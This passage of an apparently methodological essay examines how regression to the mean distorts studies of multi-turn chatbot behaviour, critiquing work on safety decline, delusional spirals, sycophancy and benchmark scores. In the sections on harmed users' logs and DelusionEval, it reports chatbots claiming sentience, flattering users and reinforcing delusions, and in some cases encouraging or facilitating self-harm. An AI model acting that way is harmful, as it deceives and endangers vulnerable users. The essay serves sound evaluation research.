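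At every turn, a conversation that has just had its first flag is exactly twice as likely to be flagged later as one that has had none. Someone could easily misreport this as "one lapse doubles the risk of another". The right-hand column shows that the risk among conversations without a flag halves over ten turns, because the riskier conversations leave the group. Someone could make the opposite mistake here and conclude that the model became safer.

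*TAF-MED* (2026) tracked this kind of first failure in 4,000 three-turn conversations with models about a user's stated plan to self-treat. A judge model labelled each reply safe, leaky or unsafe. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,789 (61.4%) later had an unsafe one, and in 1,565 of these the first unsafe reply came at turn 2. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, 495 had a safe one at turn 3.

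Both the collapse and the recovery start from a selected group, but the counts show that selection alone explains neither. Of the 2,864 conversations that had an unsafe reply at some point, 1,789 began safely. That leaves 1,075, so at most 26.9% of all conversations were unsafe at turn 1, compared with 63.0% at turn 2. Both shares cover the full set, so the follow-up messages did make the replies less safe.

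The recovery is also real, but smaller than it looks from the 495. Based on the counts, at most 343 conversations could have become unsafe at turn 3 after being safe or leaky at turn 2, so the unsafe share of all conversations fell to 59.2% or lower. This net fall could be as small as 3.8 percentage points, even though 19.6% of the conversations flagged at turn 2 returned to safe replies.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

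Some of the most alarming evidence about long conversations comes from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 such users. The researchers found them through a survey for people who felt psychologically harmed, a support organisation called the Human Line Project, and journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A separate language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

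The harm that led to a log's inclusion could have happened at any point in it, and the researchers also received the user's other conversations, so this differs from flagging one reply and reading the turns around it. But the study still selected for users whose conversations went badly at some stage, and if a log stops soon after a crisis, its last part will look worse than what came before, for the reasons already given. The researchers also excluded logs with no apparent evidence of delusions, so their statement that every log shows signs of delusional thinking follows from how they chose the logs.

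They report several patterns in how messages follow one another. For example, after a user expresses romantic interest, the chatbot is 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it is sentient. The baseline is calculated from all messages by all users, so these ratios reflect both any effect of the user's message and the clustering of romantic messages in certain conversations.

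Clustering alone can produce a ratio this large. Suppose a tenth of conversations are romantic role-play, in which 30% of messages contain a romantic statement by the chatbot whatever the user has just written, and the other conversations contain no romance. Overall, 3% of messages contain such a statement. After a romantic message from the user, the chance of at least one in the next three messages is 66%. The baseline, calculated from the overall rate as the researchers did, is 9%. The chatbot seems more than seven times as likely to respond romantically, although its behaviour within the role-play doesn't depend on the user's latest message.

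Moore, Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline treats messages as independent, and argue that this probably makes the difference look smaller than it is. They are right about the baseline. In the example, the true share of three-message stretches with a romantic statement is 6.6%, which would make the ratio ten. But even a more accurate baseline compares romantic conversations with all the others. Testing whether the user's message matters would require comparing it with other moments in the same conversation.

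They also found that conversations continue for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The regression behind this finding compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. Halfway through a conversation of 200 messages, 100 came before and 100 remain, while halfway through one of 100 messages, 50 came before and 50 remain. Holding relative position fixed therefore turns the comparison into one of total length, and the conversation before a romantic message is also about twice as long. The result shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations, but not whether the messages made those conversations longer. The paper's abstract fairly suggests that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement", but its conclusion that relational themes promoted extremely long conversations goes further than the regression allows.

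### Whether delusions feed on themselves

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to study whether users and chatbots reinforce each other's delusions. A language model marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then predicted each mark from the earlier ones, with separate terms for the chatbot's influence on the user, the user's influence on the chatbot, and the influence of each on its own later messages. In their statistical model, each delusional message adds to its sender's influence on both parties' later messages, and the added influence then fades.

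A user's message influenced the chatbot strongly, but this influence had a half-life of only about half a chatbot message. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had a half-life of 2.5 messages and, added up over time, was the largest of the four influences. A model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much worse.

Such results need careful interpretation. In the Beta(1, 9) example, a flag also predicts later flags, and a statistical model that left out the differences between conversations would mistake this for self-influence. Mehta and colleagues let the starting rate and the strengths of influence vary between users but not between conversations. If someone discusses an imagined breakthrough in physics in one conversation and recipes in another, delusional messages in the first will predict each other simply because they share a subject.

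The chatbot's influence on the user is open to the same objection. Compared with human raters, the labelling model had a precision of 0.67 on user messages, so about a third of the messages it marked as delusional were not. When the labels on the user's messages are this noisy, the chatbot's messages give extra information about the subject of the conversation, so they can help predict the user's next message even if they have no effect on the user.

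Permanent differences between conversations probably don't explain everything, though. In the Beta example, a flag predicts a flag fifty turns later as well as it predicts one on the next turn, but the half-lives Mehta and colleagues estimated are short, which suggests that something changes within a few messages. This could be real influence or subjects that come up and are dropped again.

The researchers describe their evidence as statistical dependence over time, which is necessary for a causal effect but does not establish one, and they say that the obvious experiment would be unethical. In these users' logs, delusional messages from the chatbot tended to come before delusional messages from the user, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. The logs don't show how many delusional messages the users would not have written if the chatbot had answered differently.

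A further analysis of how long influence stays high uses only conversations in which the user or the chatbot endorsed a delusion at least three times. This is reasonable for describing conversations with repeated delusions, but it leaves out those with only one delusional message, so the analysis can't show how often a first delusional message leads to more.

### Answering the same messages again

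*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much luck can affect such a selection. The researchers built a safety test from the logs of 18 of these users. They cut the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 chatbot behaviours. For each behaviour, they started with the 10% of windows in which it was most frequent, using a lower cutoff for rare behaviours, and then checked by hand that the windows showed it clearly. They gave the original text before each chatbot reply to 18 model configurations and scored the new replies, so a model never saw its own earlier answers.

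Most of the original replies with a known source came from GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested. GPT-4o's new replies to the same users and preceding text scored 50.3% in the group of behaviours that the study calls delusional, compared with 86.2% for the original replies. For sycophancy, the figures were 35.5% and 62.2%.

The researchers offer two explanations for the gap. In their results, they say it is expected because they selected harmful conversations. In their discussion, they say the original chatbots may have had different instructions, memory of other conversations or a different model version, so the test may underestimate harmful behaviour in real use. If selection caused the gap, chance made the original replies considerably more harmful than usual, and 50.3% is the better estimate of how GPT-4o responds to these messages. If the system had changed, 86.2% may be closer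 to what users would encounter.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues report rates for all the chatbot messages in the logs, and these rates help to separate the two. If selection were the only cause, the rate in the new replies should fall between the rate for all messages and the rate in the selected windows.

| Chatbot behaviour | All chatbot messages | Original replies in the selected windows | New GPT-4o replies |
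|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | 21.2% | 81.1% | 45.4% |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 81.8% | 45.1% |
| Says that others admire the user | 3.6% | 30.3% | 14.7% |
| Sums up what the user said | 36.3% | 75.2% | 21.7% |

The first three behaviours fit the prediction, but summarising what the user said does not. Its rate fell below the overall average for the logs, which selection can't cause. The two studies used different judge models, so the columns are not perfectly comparable, but something besides selection probably lowered this rate.

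Two protective behaviours, discouraging violence and discouraging self-harm, provide another check because the researchers picked windows for them in the same way. If GPT-4o's new replies were simply safer than the originals, both behaviours should become more common, whereas if selection were the cause, both should become less common. The rate of discouraging violence fell from 19.1% to 7.2%, while the rate for self-harm rose slightly, from 28.0% to 30.0%. These figures come from only 20 and 40 windows, too few to decide between the two explanations. Selection and a difference between the systems probably each explain part of the gap, in unknown proportions.

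The gap matters for claims that newer models are better. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% on the delusional behaviours, which is 70.6 points below the original replies but 34.7 points below GPT-4o's new replies to the same messages. Moore, Mock and colleagues use the smaller figure when they compare the two models directly. It is the right one for this comparison because neither model's new replies influenced which windows entered the test.

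The same feature makes these windows useful for studying change. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same messages, preceded by more of the earlier conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them. Chance variation in the original replies can't explain this difference, because GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in both conditions. However, only long conversations have 350 earlier messages, so the two rates are fully comparable only if they come from the same conversations.

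### Choosing cases by the size of the change

A researcher who wants to know why models get worse may look at the replies that worsened most. *MT-Eval*, a benchmark by Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), is an early example. It covered models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 and has 168 conversations with 1,170 turns in total. For most of the turns, the researchers also wrote a version that a model could answer without the conversation, and compared the scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

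To explain the difference, they took five of the best models and read the ten replies per model and task with the largest gap between the two settings, 200 in all. They concluded that 49.5% of these replies had ignored earlier instructions, that errors earlier in the conversation had misled the model in 48%, and that the remaining 2.5% were mistakes by the judge model. (One of the four tasks had no stand-alone version, and the paper does not explain how the researchers ranked its replies.)

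This rule selects on both scores, because a reply has a large gap if the model scored low in the conversation and high outside it. Bad luck in the first setting and good luck in the second both widen the gap. With 1,170 turns and four tasks, a model gives about 290 replies per task. If the model were equally good in both settings and each score had independent noise with an SD of one point, the ten largest gaps for each task would still average about three points. Someone who read those ten replies would find a fault in each, since each had scored low, and the faults would seem to explain a decline that had not happened.

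The percentages therefore describe the faults in the most extreme replies, not how much each fault contributed to the average decline. To see whether ignored instructions are typical of conversations, the researchers would have needed a comparison, such as equally bad replies to the stand-alone versions. They could also have read the ten replies per task with the largest gaps in the other direction, where the stand-alone reply was presumably the faulty one.

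Other results in the paper don't depend on this selection. Averaged over all the turns with a stand-alone version, all 11 models scored lower in conversation, with drops ranging from 0.33 points for GPT-4 to 2.08 points for the larger Llama 2 model. To test whether errors build up, Kwan and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with correct ones. On a task that added a new instruction at each turn, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 6.58 to 7.38 and left GPT-4's almost unchanged, at 7.85 and 7.86. They note that correct replies also serve as examples for the model to copy, so not all of the gain comes from removing errors. Still, this experiment is much better evidence than the 48% figure that earlier errors matter, because it covers every conversation in the task.

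### What severe cases can show

Defenders of harm-selected samples can answer that the researchers were not trying to estimate a trend. Severe cases are rare, and a random sample of ordinary conversations may contain very few. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million interactions with Claude from one week in December 2025. By its estimates, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, and about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. A random sample of 4,761 of these conversations, the same number as in the 19 users' logs, would be expected to contain only three or four with that severe potential for distortion.

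Selecting severe cases is the right approach for describing what happens in them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. They report that the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Even one reply that encourages or facilitates self-harm shows, without a baseline, that a deployed chatbot can respond this way. The 9.9% should not be applied to users in general, because people whose chatbot encouraged them may have been more likely to come to harm and so to enter the study.

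The researchers similarly write that their codes describe what happened to their participants and can't separate delusional conversations from others. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, but many users who came to no harm may do so too. A description of severe cases can still suggest which behaviours to test for, and the windows in *DelusionEval* are one result. It can also establish the order of events in a particular log, such as whether the user or the chatbot first raised the idea that the chatbot was conscious. Regression to the mean becomes relevant only when someone generalises from that log to what usually comes next.

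## How to tell the false change from a real one

Regression to the mean cannot change the average score across all conversations from one turn to the next, because good and bad luck cancel out over the full set at each turn. If that average rises or falls by more than chance would explain, the change has another cause.

The conversations in the set must not have been chosen by score. If a benchmark's builders kept only opening messages that some earlier model answered badly, the first turn will be harder than the later ones throughout the benchmark. Other models will seem to recover at turn 2, even in the average over every conversation.

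### A dip at the second turn

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that looks like regression to the mean but needs another explanation. The study tested ten speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a spoken message and answer aloud, and checked each reply against seven to nine yes/no criteria. All ten systems scored lower at turn 2 than at turn 1, and seven of them rose again at turn 3. The average score fell from 78.5 to 72.7, then rose to 75.9. Human replies in the same test scored 67.4, 68.2 and 66.7 at turns 1, 2 and 3.

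Selection could have caused the dip only if someone had chosen dialogues with high first scores. Du and colleagues screened their 1,500 or more draft dialogues for coherence, naturalness and testability, and kept about 19%. Their judge models scored all 270 test samples, and the main text mentions no selection by score. It also doesn't give the number of dialogues in each turn's average, so the averages for different turns may not cover exactly the same dialogues.

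Du and colleagues' explanation is that the systems struggle when they first have to take earlier turns into account, then regain coherence by giving longer answers. The human scores support the first part of this, because the human replies should also have scored lower if the second messages had been harder or their criteria stricter. But every system received the same dialogues, so the ten dips are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be.

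The second half has less support. Content density, a measure of how much of a reply is new information, fell between turns 1 and 3 in all ten systems. But the systems that lost the most density after turn 2 were not the ones that recovered most. GPT-4o Realtime's density fell from 92.4 to 77.5, and its quality fell by 3.4 points. GLM-4-Voice's density hardly changed, and its quality rose by 11.2 points. The judges may also have contributed to the recovery. Judge models comparing two replies chose the longer one 52% to 59% of the time, so longer answers at turn 3 may have scored higher without being better. Those figures come from paired comparisons, and the bias may be weaker when a judge works through a list of criteria.

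### Other causes of a rise or fall

The most obvious rival explanation for a fall in scores is that the messages got harder. Users often start with a simple request and add complications, which lowers the average score over all conversations. Scores fall in conversations that started well and in those that started badly, and other models (or people) given the same messages tend to show the fall too. If a researcher changes the order of the messages, the low scores move with the difficult messages. When every conversation has the same order, as in Ma and colleagues' programming study, researchers can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the turn number.

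A score ceiling can make a real improvement look like regression to the mean. Suppose three groups of conversations start at 70, 80 and 90 on a 100-point scale, with no turn noise, and the model's replies then improve by 15 points in all of them. The scores become 85, 95 and 100, because the last group can't reach 105. The best starters gain least, as they would under regression to the mean, even though chance played no part. A floor has the corresponding effect on scores that fall. In either case, many scores bunch at the end of the scale. A ceiling hides part of any real improvement, but it doesn't move the average if behaviour stays the same.

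When some conversations end early, the mix of those that remain changes. The 2,700 conversations from the first section have levels of 55, 70 or 85 and noise of −15, 0 or +15. Suppose users leave after any reply that scores 40. Only level-55 conversations can score that low, and 300 of them do so at turn 1.

| Conversations averaged | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those still running at each turn | 70.0 | 71.9 | +1.9 |
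| Only those that reached turn 2 | 73.8 | 71.9 | −1.9 |

The first row rises because some of the worst conversations have ended. Researchers often deal with this by analysing only the conversations that lasted, but this reintroduces regression to the mean. The second row falls because the analysis leaves out conversations that ended after a bad first turn. Counting the conversations at each turn reveals the problem, and the first scores of those that ended early show whether users left at random. Automated tests that stop as soon as an attack succeeds have the same weakness.

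The judge model can also create a false change if it reads the earlier turns. It might score a good reply lower because the previous one was bad, which makes neighbouring scores more alike and hides some of the false recovery. Or it might score the reply higher because it looks good by comparison, which exaggerates the recovery. If the judge gives higher scores to replies of the same quality as transcripts get longer, the average over all conversations rises. To detect these effects, a researcher can have the judge score the same reply with and without the earlier turns. Any difference comes from the judging. This test fails for replies that make no sense alone, such as "the second option". For those, the researcher can keep the user's messages and replace only the model's earlier replies.

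### Plotting both extremes and the whole set

The simplest check is to plot separate lines for the conversations that started worst, those that started best and all conversations. If selection produced the change, the outer lines move towards the middle one, which stays flat. A researcher who plots only the worst starters can't make this comparison.

The middle line also shows how much of a group's change the other conversations share. William Trochim's teaching page, *Regression to the mean*, gives an example in which a population's average rises from 50 to 65 between two tests whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. A group that averaged 30 on the first test can expect to average 55 on the second. Of its 25-point gain, 15 points are the gain of the whole population and 10 are false change. In the notation of the earlier sections:

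expected change in a selected group = change in the overall average + (1 − r)(μ − m)

where μ and m are the first averages of all conversations and of the selected group. Kelly and Price mention a natural case in which the two occur together. Birds lose weight while they feed their nestlings, and the birds that were heaviest at the start lose the most.

When the groups cover every conversation, their changes, weighted by group size, must add up to the overall change. In Linden's simulation with a correlation of 0.25, average cost fell by $1,418 for the costliest fifth of people and rose by $354 for the rest, so the weighted changes cancel. His survey data don't balance. The 34 people with low health scores gained 8.3 points, while he describes the other 84 as unchanged, reasoning that their average was already close to the whole sample's and had nowhere to regress to. But if the 84 really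 didn't change, the average of all 118 people rose by about 2.4 points. Regression to the mean can't cause that, so part of the gain Linden attributes to it must have another source. Adding 2.4 points to the 4.2 that the formula predicts from the low-scoring group's actual first average gives 6.6, much closer to the observed 8.3.

The chart doesn't show whether the convergence is real or due to luck, because it would look the same if bad conversations had really improved and good ones had really deteriorated to the same extent.

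### Selecting on the last turn and looking backwards

As the first section's example showed, a false change reverses direction when conversations are selected by their last scores instead of their first. A researcher can check for this by selecting the conversations with the lowest last scores and looking at how they began. Kenny (1999), in *Primer on Regression Artifacts*, lists this time-reversed analysis among the main themes of his book with Donald Campbell.

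The next table applies it to the earlier example, in which scores have a mean of 60 and an SD of 15, and the researcher selects the lowest tenth. The first two rows assume a between-turn correlation of 0.4. The third assumes that there is no noise and that every conversation moves halfway to the mean.

| What happens to the conversations | Change from first to last turn, lowest tenth on the first turn | Change from first to last turn, lowest tenth on the last turn |
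|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +15.8 | −15.8 |
| All improve by 6 points | +21.8 | −9.8 |
| All move halfway to the mean | +13.2 | +13.2 |

If nothing happens, the two changes are equal and opposite. A shift that affects all conversations equally adds the same amount to both, so its size is the average of the two columns, (21.8 − 9.8)/2 = 6. Real convergence produces a rise in both columns, since the same conversations are at the bottom on both turns. The check also reveals a ceiling. In the earlier example with three groups, the conversations with the highest last scores gained the least, whereas regression to the mean would make them seem to have gained the most.

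If the forward and backward selections give mirror-image results, nothing changed on balance, but individual conversations may still have changed in opposite directions. Calculating the shift also assumes that the spread of scores is the same on both turns. The backward selection is as untrustworthy alone as the forward one. Trochim describes researchers who find no overall effect, look at the people with the best final scores, and find that these "success stories" gained a great deal since the first test.

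### Comparing the spread of scores

The standard deviation of all scores shrinks if conversations really become more alike, but not if the only change is that a selected group returns to the mean.

Secrist's *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* went wrong because it grouped firms by their results in one year. The group averages then drew closer together in later years across many measures of profit and expense. When Secrist replied to Hotelling's critical review, Hotelling (1934) answered that a careful reader would not be misled, because Secrist had not meant to prove that firms tend to become mediocre, though the book's thesis, read correctly, was trivial.

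Hotelling showed that if firms are grouped by narrow ranges of their first result, the variance of the group averages one year later will be r² times what it was, where r is the correlation between results in successive years. This assumes that the variance of all firms' results stays the same and that the relationship between the two years is a straight line. With a correlation of 0.4, group averages with an SD of 15 points will have an SD of 6 points a year later, although the individual results are as spread out as before. Hotelling compared demonstrating this with a long and costly study of business ratios to proving the multiplication table "by arranging elephants in rows and columns", and then repeating the exercise with other animals.

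A researcher can make Secrist's mistake by sorting conversations into five bands by first score and reporting that the band averages converge. The researcher can avoid it by calculating the standard deviation of the individual scores on each turn rather than that of the band averages.

A constant SD rules out strong convergence but not other changes. The SD stays the same if every score falls by ten points, or if new differences between conversations replace the ones that disappear. It can also shrink without convergence if scores approach a ceiling, the most extreme conversations end, or later messages are easier to judge consistently. Small samples make the SD itself uncertain, with a standard error of about 7% of its value for 100 conversations.

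### Simulating a model that never changes

The charts show the direction of a false change, but a simulation may be needed to show whether it is large enough to account for what a study found. The researcher measures the mean and spread of the scores and the correlations between turns in an unselected set, then generates thousands of artificial sets with the same spread and correlations but one mean for all turns. Applying the study's selection rule to each artificial set shows the range of changes to expect from a model whose behaviour never changes.

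*Regression to the Mean in Pre–Post Testing*, a letter to the editor, uses this method to criticise a study of undergraduate laboratory courses. Blumer and Beck had sorted students into quarters by their first score on a test of experimental design and tested each quarter separately for improvement. They argued that guided-inquiry lessons may help the least prepared students most. Their tests assumed that a quarter unaffected by the lessons would not change at all. The letter reports a simulation of 10,000 sets of scores with a correlation of 0.6 and no effect of teaching, in which the lowest quarter still rose substantially and the highest fell substantially. If scores are normally distributed, that correlation gives the lowest quarter a false rise of about half an SD. The letter also compares the spread of the real scores before and after the course and finds it about the same, which gives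 no sign that the weakest students had caught up. The lessons may still have helped, but the tests probably exaggerated any extra benefit for the weakest students.

In the example with a mean of 60, suppose a researcher selects the lowest 100 of 1,000 conversations. About 95% of simulated rises will then lie between 13 and 19 points, so an observed rise of 17 points needs no further explanation, but one of 25 does. The simulation also generates each conversation's level, which shows that nearly six in ten of the selected conversations do not have levels in the lowest tenth. Kenny similarly suggests that as many as 40% of people classified as extreme, for example as gifted or in need of surgery, may not be.

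The accuracy of a simulation depends on the correlations put into it. If a researcher measures them within the selected group, they will usually be too low, and the simulation will overestimate the false change. Real changes that differ between conversations also lower the correlation, and are then counted as chance. If the scores are skewed, the simulated scores need the same skew, or the simulation will repeat the errors of the normal-curve formula.

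The letter's second method swaps the first and second scores of randomly chosen students, so it doesn't require choosing a distribution. The swaps preserve the correlation between the scores but remove any effect of test order. Repeating this many times, and sorting the students into quarters each time, gives the changes to expect if order made no difference. For longer conversations, a researcher could pick about half at random and reverse the whole sequence of scores in each, which keeps neighbouring turns next to each other. Either version needs all the conversations, because in a group already chosen for low first scores, the first turn is not interchangeable with the others.

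### Following a selected group when nobody intervenes

A researcher can sometimes observe what happens to similar untreated cases instead of simulating an unchanging process. Linden did this by tracking the medical costs of health-plan members with coronary artery disease, congestive heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease over two years when no programme for chronic illness was in place.

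| Group, by cost in the first year | Average cost, year 1 | Average cost, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Costliest fifth | About $20,000 to $27,000 | About $7,000 to $10,000 |
| Cheapest fifth | Under $300 | $4,700 to $8,000 |

If the health plan had enrolled its most expensive patients in a programme after the first year, it would probably have credited the programme with savings of well over $10,000 per patient.

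To test whether a safeguard improves conversations, a company can apply the same selection rule to logs from before the safeguard existed. If it starts sending a safety reminder after any reply that scores below 40, it can find the replies below 40 in its older logs and see how far the next score rose without a reminder. Only a larger rise in the new logs would count in favour of the reminder.

The older cases must resemble the newer ones, because a different model version, a change in the users or a new judge model can alter the level and correlation of the scores, and therefore the size of the false change. Cases that drop out can also distort the comparison. Linden's figures cover only people who stayed enrolled for both years, so they leave out anyone who died. In a group with heart failure, those deaths may have included some people whose costs would otherwise have stayed high.

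### Dismissing a real change

A critic can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real change because regression to the mean might explain it. Nesselroade and colleagues complained that researchers invoke regression too readily and often simplistically. Some regression is possible in almost any study that selects by score, so pointing this out settles very little. The critic also has to show that the regression is large enough, and in the right direction, to explain the change.

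If a researcher selects the 10% of conversations with the best first safety scores, their average might fall by 25 points from 86.3. There are no later scores for the other conversations, but a comparable unselected set has a mean of 60 and a between-turn correlation of 0.4. Regression to the mean then accounts for 15.8 points of the fall and leaves 9.2 unexplained. It could account for the entire fall only if the correlation were about 0.05, which would make a conversation's first score almost useless for predicting its later ones. Researchers can check the correlation by scoring a few hundred unselected conversations at both the first turn and a later one.

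Some real changes don't show up in a selected group's average score. Kenny writes that, after accounting for regression to the mean, a person whose score stays the same may have changed the most. Suppose the conversations with the worst first scores average 33.7 on the first turn and still average 33.7 on the fifth. With a correlation of 0.4 between the two turns' scores, the average would have risen to 49.5 if the model's behaviour hadn't changed. The unchanged average therefore means there was a real decline of about 16 points, which a researcher checking only for false recoveries would miss.

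## Study designs that avoid the problem

Before collecting data, a researcher can design a study to prevent false change instead of estimating it afterwards. This is easier with language models than with patients or schoolchildren, because a model can answer the same message many times without remembering its earlier answers. The right comparison depends on whether the researcher wants to know if conversation makes models worse, if one bad reply leads to others, or if a safeguard helps once a conversation has gone wrong.

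### The same task in one message and over several turns

In the simplest design, the researcher gives a model the same tasks under two or more conditions and keeps every result instead of selecting conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) used this design with 600 instructions from six kinds of task, such as writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. It split each instruction into short pieces, with the general aim in the first piece and one added detail in each of the others.

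One study tested 15 models in three conditions, with ten runs per instruction in each. The model received the original instruction in one message, the same instruction split into pieces and listed in one message, or those pieces over several turns from a simulated user who revealed at most one per turn. Scores in the multi-turn condition were on average 39% lower than with the original instruction. With the list they were only about 5% lower, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop.

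Laban and Hayashi did use scores to choose their instructions. In preliminary runs, they dropped any instruction that scored less than 80% of its original score when reworded as a list, in either the original or a shuffled order. This makes the 5% loss less informative, because they had already removed the instructions that rewording affected most. But they didn't use multi-turn scores to choose instructions, so the selection can't explain the 39% loss. Another rule favoured the multi-turn condition. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so the model could make several attempts, but it had only one when everything came in a single message.

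They also tried two remedies with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the four tasks with pass/fail scores.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

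Giving the full list at the end raised scores by 16 to 18 points. Some of that gain may come from having one more attempt, as in the retry studies described earlier. The two conditions in which the last message the model receives contains the full list make a more informative comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.9 points lower, and GPT-4o 14.3 points lower, when a conversation came before the list. The earlier turns must have lowered the scores, although this comparison can't separate the effect of the user's fragments from that of the model's own replies.

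The 39% figure comes from comparing two ways of giving an instruction, so it does not show that models get worse from turn to turn. When Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, the number of pieces made little difference. In a translation task where each turn added two more sentences to translate, neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o got worse. Both results suggest that models do worse because they start work on an incomplete request, not because the conversation is long.

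### How much of a failed conversation is luck

Running each instruction ten times also shows how much the results vary by chance. Laban and Hayashi define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the single-message to the multi-turn condition, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

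On a pass/fail task, two passes in ten runs are enough for full aptitude, so aptitude can stay the same while the pass rate halves. The figures therefore mean that few instructions became impossible, and that more often the same model passed an instruction in some runs and failed it in others.

Any selection of failed multi-turn conversations will include many that failed by chance. Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone badly to start a new one with the same information. The advice is sensible, but users who follow it will usually see an improvement even if new conversations are no better on average, because people restart mainly after failures. To show that restarting works better than continuing, a researcher would need to randomly assign failed conversations to be restarted or continued.

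### Grouping conversations by what the model did

Laban and Hayashi suggest that the drop may occur because models answer too early and then rely too much on their first attempt. To test this, they grouped the multi-turn conversations on code and mathematics by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

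This evidence is much weaker than the comparison between conditions, because the researchers did not decide when a model would answer. Models may answer early on some kinds of problem and ask questions on others, and the problems may differ in difficulty. The stopping rule could also produce much of the pattern. If the fifths refer to the turns that took place, a conversation planned for six turns that ends with a right first answer at turn 3 counts as one in which the model waited until the end. Except for very short conversations, every conversation with a right first answer would then fall into the last group, and the earlier groups would contain only conversations in which the first answer was wrong.

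Another of their comparisons controls for difficulty. They sorted each model's ten runs on the same instruction by average reply length and put two runs in each of five groups. Across the six tasks, the average score was 40.7 for the shortest replies and 35.6 for the longest. Easy and hard instructions are equally common in all five groups, so difficulty can't explain the gap. But long replies may be a result as well as a cause of a conversation going badly, since a model that has misunderstood the user keeps adding to its earlier answer.

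A stronger test of either explanation would control the behaviour experimentally. The researcher could tell the model in a randomly chosen half of the runs not to attempt an answer until the user has finished, and then compare the average scores of the two halves.

### A model's own single-turn reply as the baseline

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's reply to a request at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request alone. The requests came from AlpacaEval, a standard set of single-turn prompts. Each conversation placed up to seven related exchanges before the request, which always made sense without them. A judge model, GPT-4.1, then chose between the two replies. A win rate of 50% for the end-of-conversation reply would mean that the conversation made no difference. Nine of the ten models fell below this, with win rates from 34.0% to 48.5%,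 while Qwen 3 8B reached 53.2%.

In one test, an older version of GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, and every model saw the same ones, so bad luck in a model's own early replies could not lower its final score. But the test measures how a model continues a conversation after replies another model wrote, which may differ from how it continues after its own.

The size of the loss is also uncertain, because it nearly disappears on the study's other measure. Against GPT-4's single-turn replies, GPT-5 Nano won 68.2% of comparisons at the end of a conversation and 68.0% without one. Against its own single-turn replies, its replies at the end of a conversation won 41.1% of comparisons. Only the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for reply length. If models write shorter replies late in a conversation and the judge prefers longer ones, the uncorrected comparison would show a loss even if quality had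 not changed.

### Redrawing the selected reply

Some questions require selection. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model recovers after an unsafe first reply, when most first replies are safe. The researcher can select conversations by their original first replies, have the same model answer exactly the same preceding text again, and use the new reply's score as the baseline in place of the original score. Because the new reply played no part in the selection, it is no more likely than any other reply to be unusually bad by chance.

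In the 0–100 example, the lowest tenth of conversations averages 33.7 on the first turn and 49.5 later, although nothing changes. If all the turn noise comes from the model's word choice and the judge's inconsistency, the redraws will also average 49.5, which removes the false rise.

A redraw can't remove noise from the user's message, because the message stays the same. Suppose, as before, that differences between conversations contribute 90 of the total variance of 225, and differences between messages contribute another 90. Suppose also that word choice contributes 25 and the judge 20. The next table shows how much false rise remains with different baselines.

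| Baseline for the selected group | Average score | False rise by a later turn |
|---|---|---|
| The score used to select | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| The same reply, scored by a second judge | 36.0 | 13.5 |
| A redraw, newly scored | 38.9 | 10.5 |
| A reply to a new message in the same conversation | 49.5 | 0 |

Adding a second judge takes little extra work, but it leaves most of the false rise in place. It removes only the noise that comes from the first judge, and it removes all of that noise only if the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

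Removing the rest requires a new message. In a simulated study, the simulated user can write another opening message for the same scenario, and the researcher can use the model's reply as the baseline. With recorded conversations, the researcher can select on turn 1 and measure change from turn 2, as Nesselroade and colleagues recommended. Sunil Kripalani describes the medical version in a commentary in *Implementation Science Workshop* (Lynch, Wajnberg and colleagues, 2016). Researchers choose patients by an extreme measurement, then measure them again before treatment starts and use only the new measurement as the baseline. The delay can be a serious drawback in medicine, where patients may have to wait months for treatment. In a conversation the delay is only one turn, but the researcher can no longer measure any real change between turns 1 and 2.

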